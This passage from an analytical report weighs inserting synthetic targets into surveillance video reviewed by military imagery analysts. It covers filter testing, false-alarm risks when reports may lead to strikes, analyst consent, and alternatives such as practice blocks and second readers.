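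| Real targets the filter passes | Synthetic targets it passes | Combined hit rate in the test | True combined hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| 80% | 99% | 79% | 64% |
| 95% | 60% | 48% | 76% |

The middle row is the dangerous one, because the test would reassure everyone while the filter discarded a fifth of the real targets.

There is some evidence that synthetic images can represent real ones well enough to adjust a filter. Martinson (2021), in *Training Rare Object Detection in Satellite Imagery With Synthetic GAN*, used them to choose the cut-off for a detector of rare objects, with only six labelled examples of the target. This halved the number of images people had to review and kept 95% of the targets. The result is encouraging for known objects in still images, but it doesn't show that the method would work for disguised vehicles in video. Wisniewski, Rana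 and colleagues (2024), in *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data*, point out that models trained on synthetic data still have to be tested on real data. Operators could run a few hundred archived clips of real targets through the filter and compare their pass rate with that of the synthetic targets.

### False alarms when a report may lead to a strike

A false alarm at an airport usually leads to a bag search and a delay of a few minutes, but in targeting it may contribute to an attack on civilians. Analysts often work from poor pictures. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* quotes Heather Linebaugh, a former US Air Force imagery analyst, on video so pixelated that a supposed weapon might be a shovel.

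Insertions could make this worse by making analysts more willing to report a target. Suppose an analyst's hit rate rises from 72% to 80% only because the analyst accepts weaker evidence. If the analyst began with false alarms on 1% of clips without a target, that rate would rise to about 1.9%. This would add about nine false alarms per shift, or more than 100 for each additional real target found. The increase would be smaller if insertions instead led analysts to look in better places, as the eye-tracking experiment with letters suggests.

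Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the decision the analyst is making. If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, as it might be when the analyst only asks a colleague to take a second look, then by the formula for the best criterion, a searcher with a d' of 2 should set the criterion ln(10)/2, or about 1.15, lower than if the two errors were equally bad. If a false alarm is ten times worse, because it could lead to a strike, the same searcher should raise the criterion by that amount. In that situation, searchers' reluctance to report rare targets may protect people.

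Insertions therefore make more sense for an initial search than for the judgement that a person or vehicle is a lawful target. They could still influence that later judgement, because the next person to read that a trained analyst saw a weapon may not know how uncertain the analyst was. Any trial should count false alarms on untouched clips before and after insertions begin, and stop if they rise beyond a limit set in advance.

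### Trust and consent

In the hypothetical year, about 20 of every 21 targets the analyst found would be synthetic. An analyst might wonder whether each new target was a test and hesitate over the real one. Another might report doubtful objects more freely, expecting the software to catch any mistake. An analyst might also get used to treating the people on the screen as unreal. The airport studies have little bearing on this last risk because screeners look for objects in bags.

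Analysts should know that synthetic targets are inserted, roughly how often, who sees the scores and whether the scores can affect their careers. Telling them need not defeat the purpose, since airport screeners know in general terms that the airport uses TIP. Commanders who rely on the analysts' reports should also agree to the arrangement, because they would bear the consequences of an escape. People also seem to accept inserted images more readily when the images are relevant to their task. Some of Donald's participants found unrelated images annoying and distracting, but none said this about images of the behaviours they were looking for.

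### Practice blocks and second readers

A separate practice block could provide much of the benefit with almost no risk of contaminating live intelligence. Before or during a shift, an analyst could search 40 archived clips, half of them containing targets, on an isolated computer and get feedback after each clip. The analyst would see the same 20 extra targets as with the insertions and review 4% more clips. In the first probe experiment, such a block worked about as well as scattered probes.

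The main drawback is that analysts know they are practising, so a practice block can't measure how well they search during ordinary work. The block may also leave them expecting targets too often, or its effect may wear off before the end of a long shift. The known cases could include many harmless look-alikes to discourage false alarms.

A second reader can find real targets of any kind, including those missing from every library. If two analysts each found 72% of targets independently, together they would find 92%. That would add 50 targets over the hypothetical year, with about 50 extra false alarms for each additional target. But it would also add 250,000 clip reviews, compared with 10,000 for the practice blocks.

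Real pairs would probably gain less, because both analysts would miss some of the same targets, and searching in pairs was one of the remedies that failed with volunteers in 2007. The second reader might be more useful reviewing a sample of the clips that the filter discarded, or the clips that the first analyst was unsure about.

Practice blocks are the better first choice for an employer that mainly wants analysts to find more targets. Unlike practice blocks, insertion can measure how people and filters perform when nobody knows which clip is the test. Recorded video is enough for that measurement, so there is little reason to put fictional targets into a live feed.
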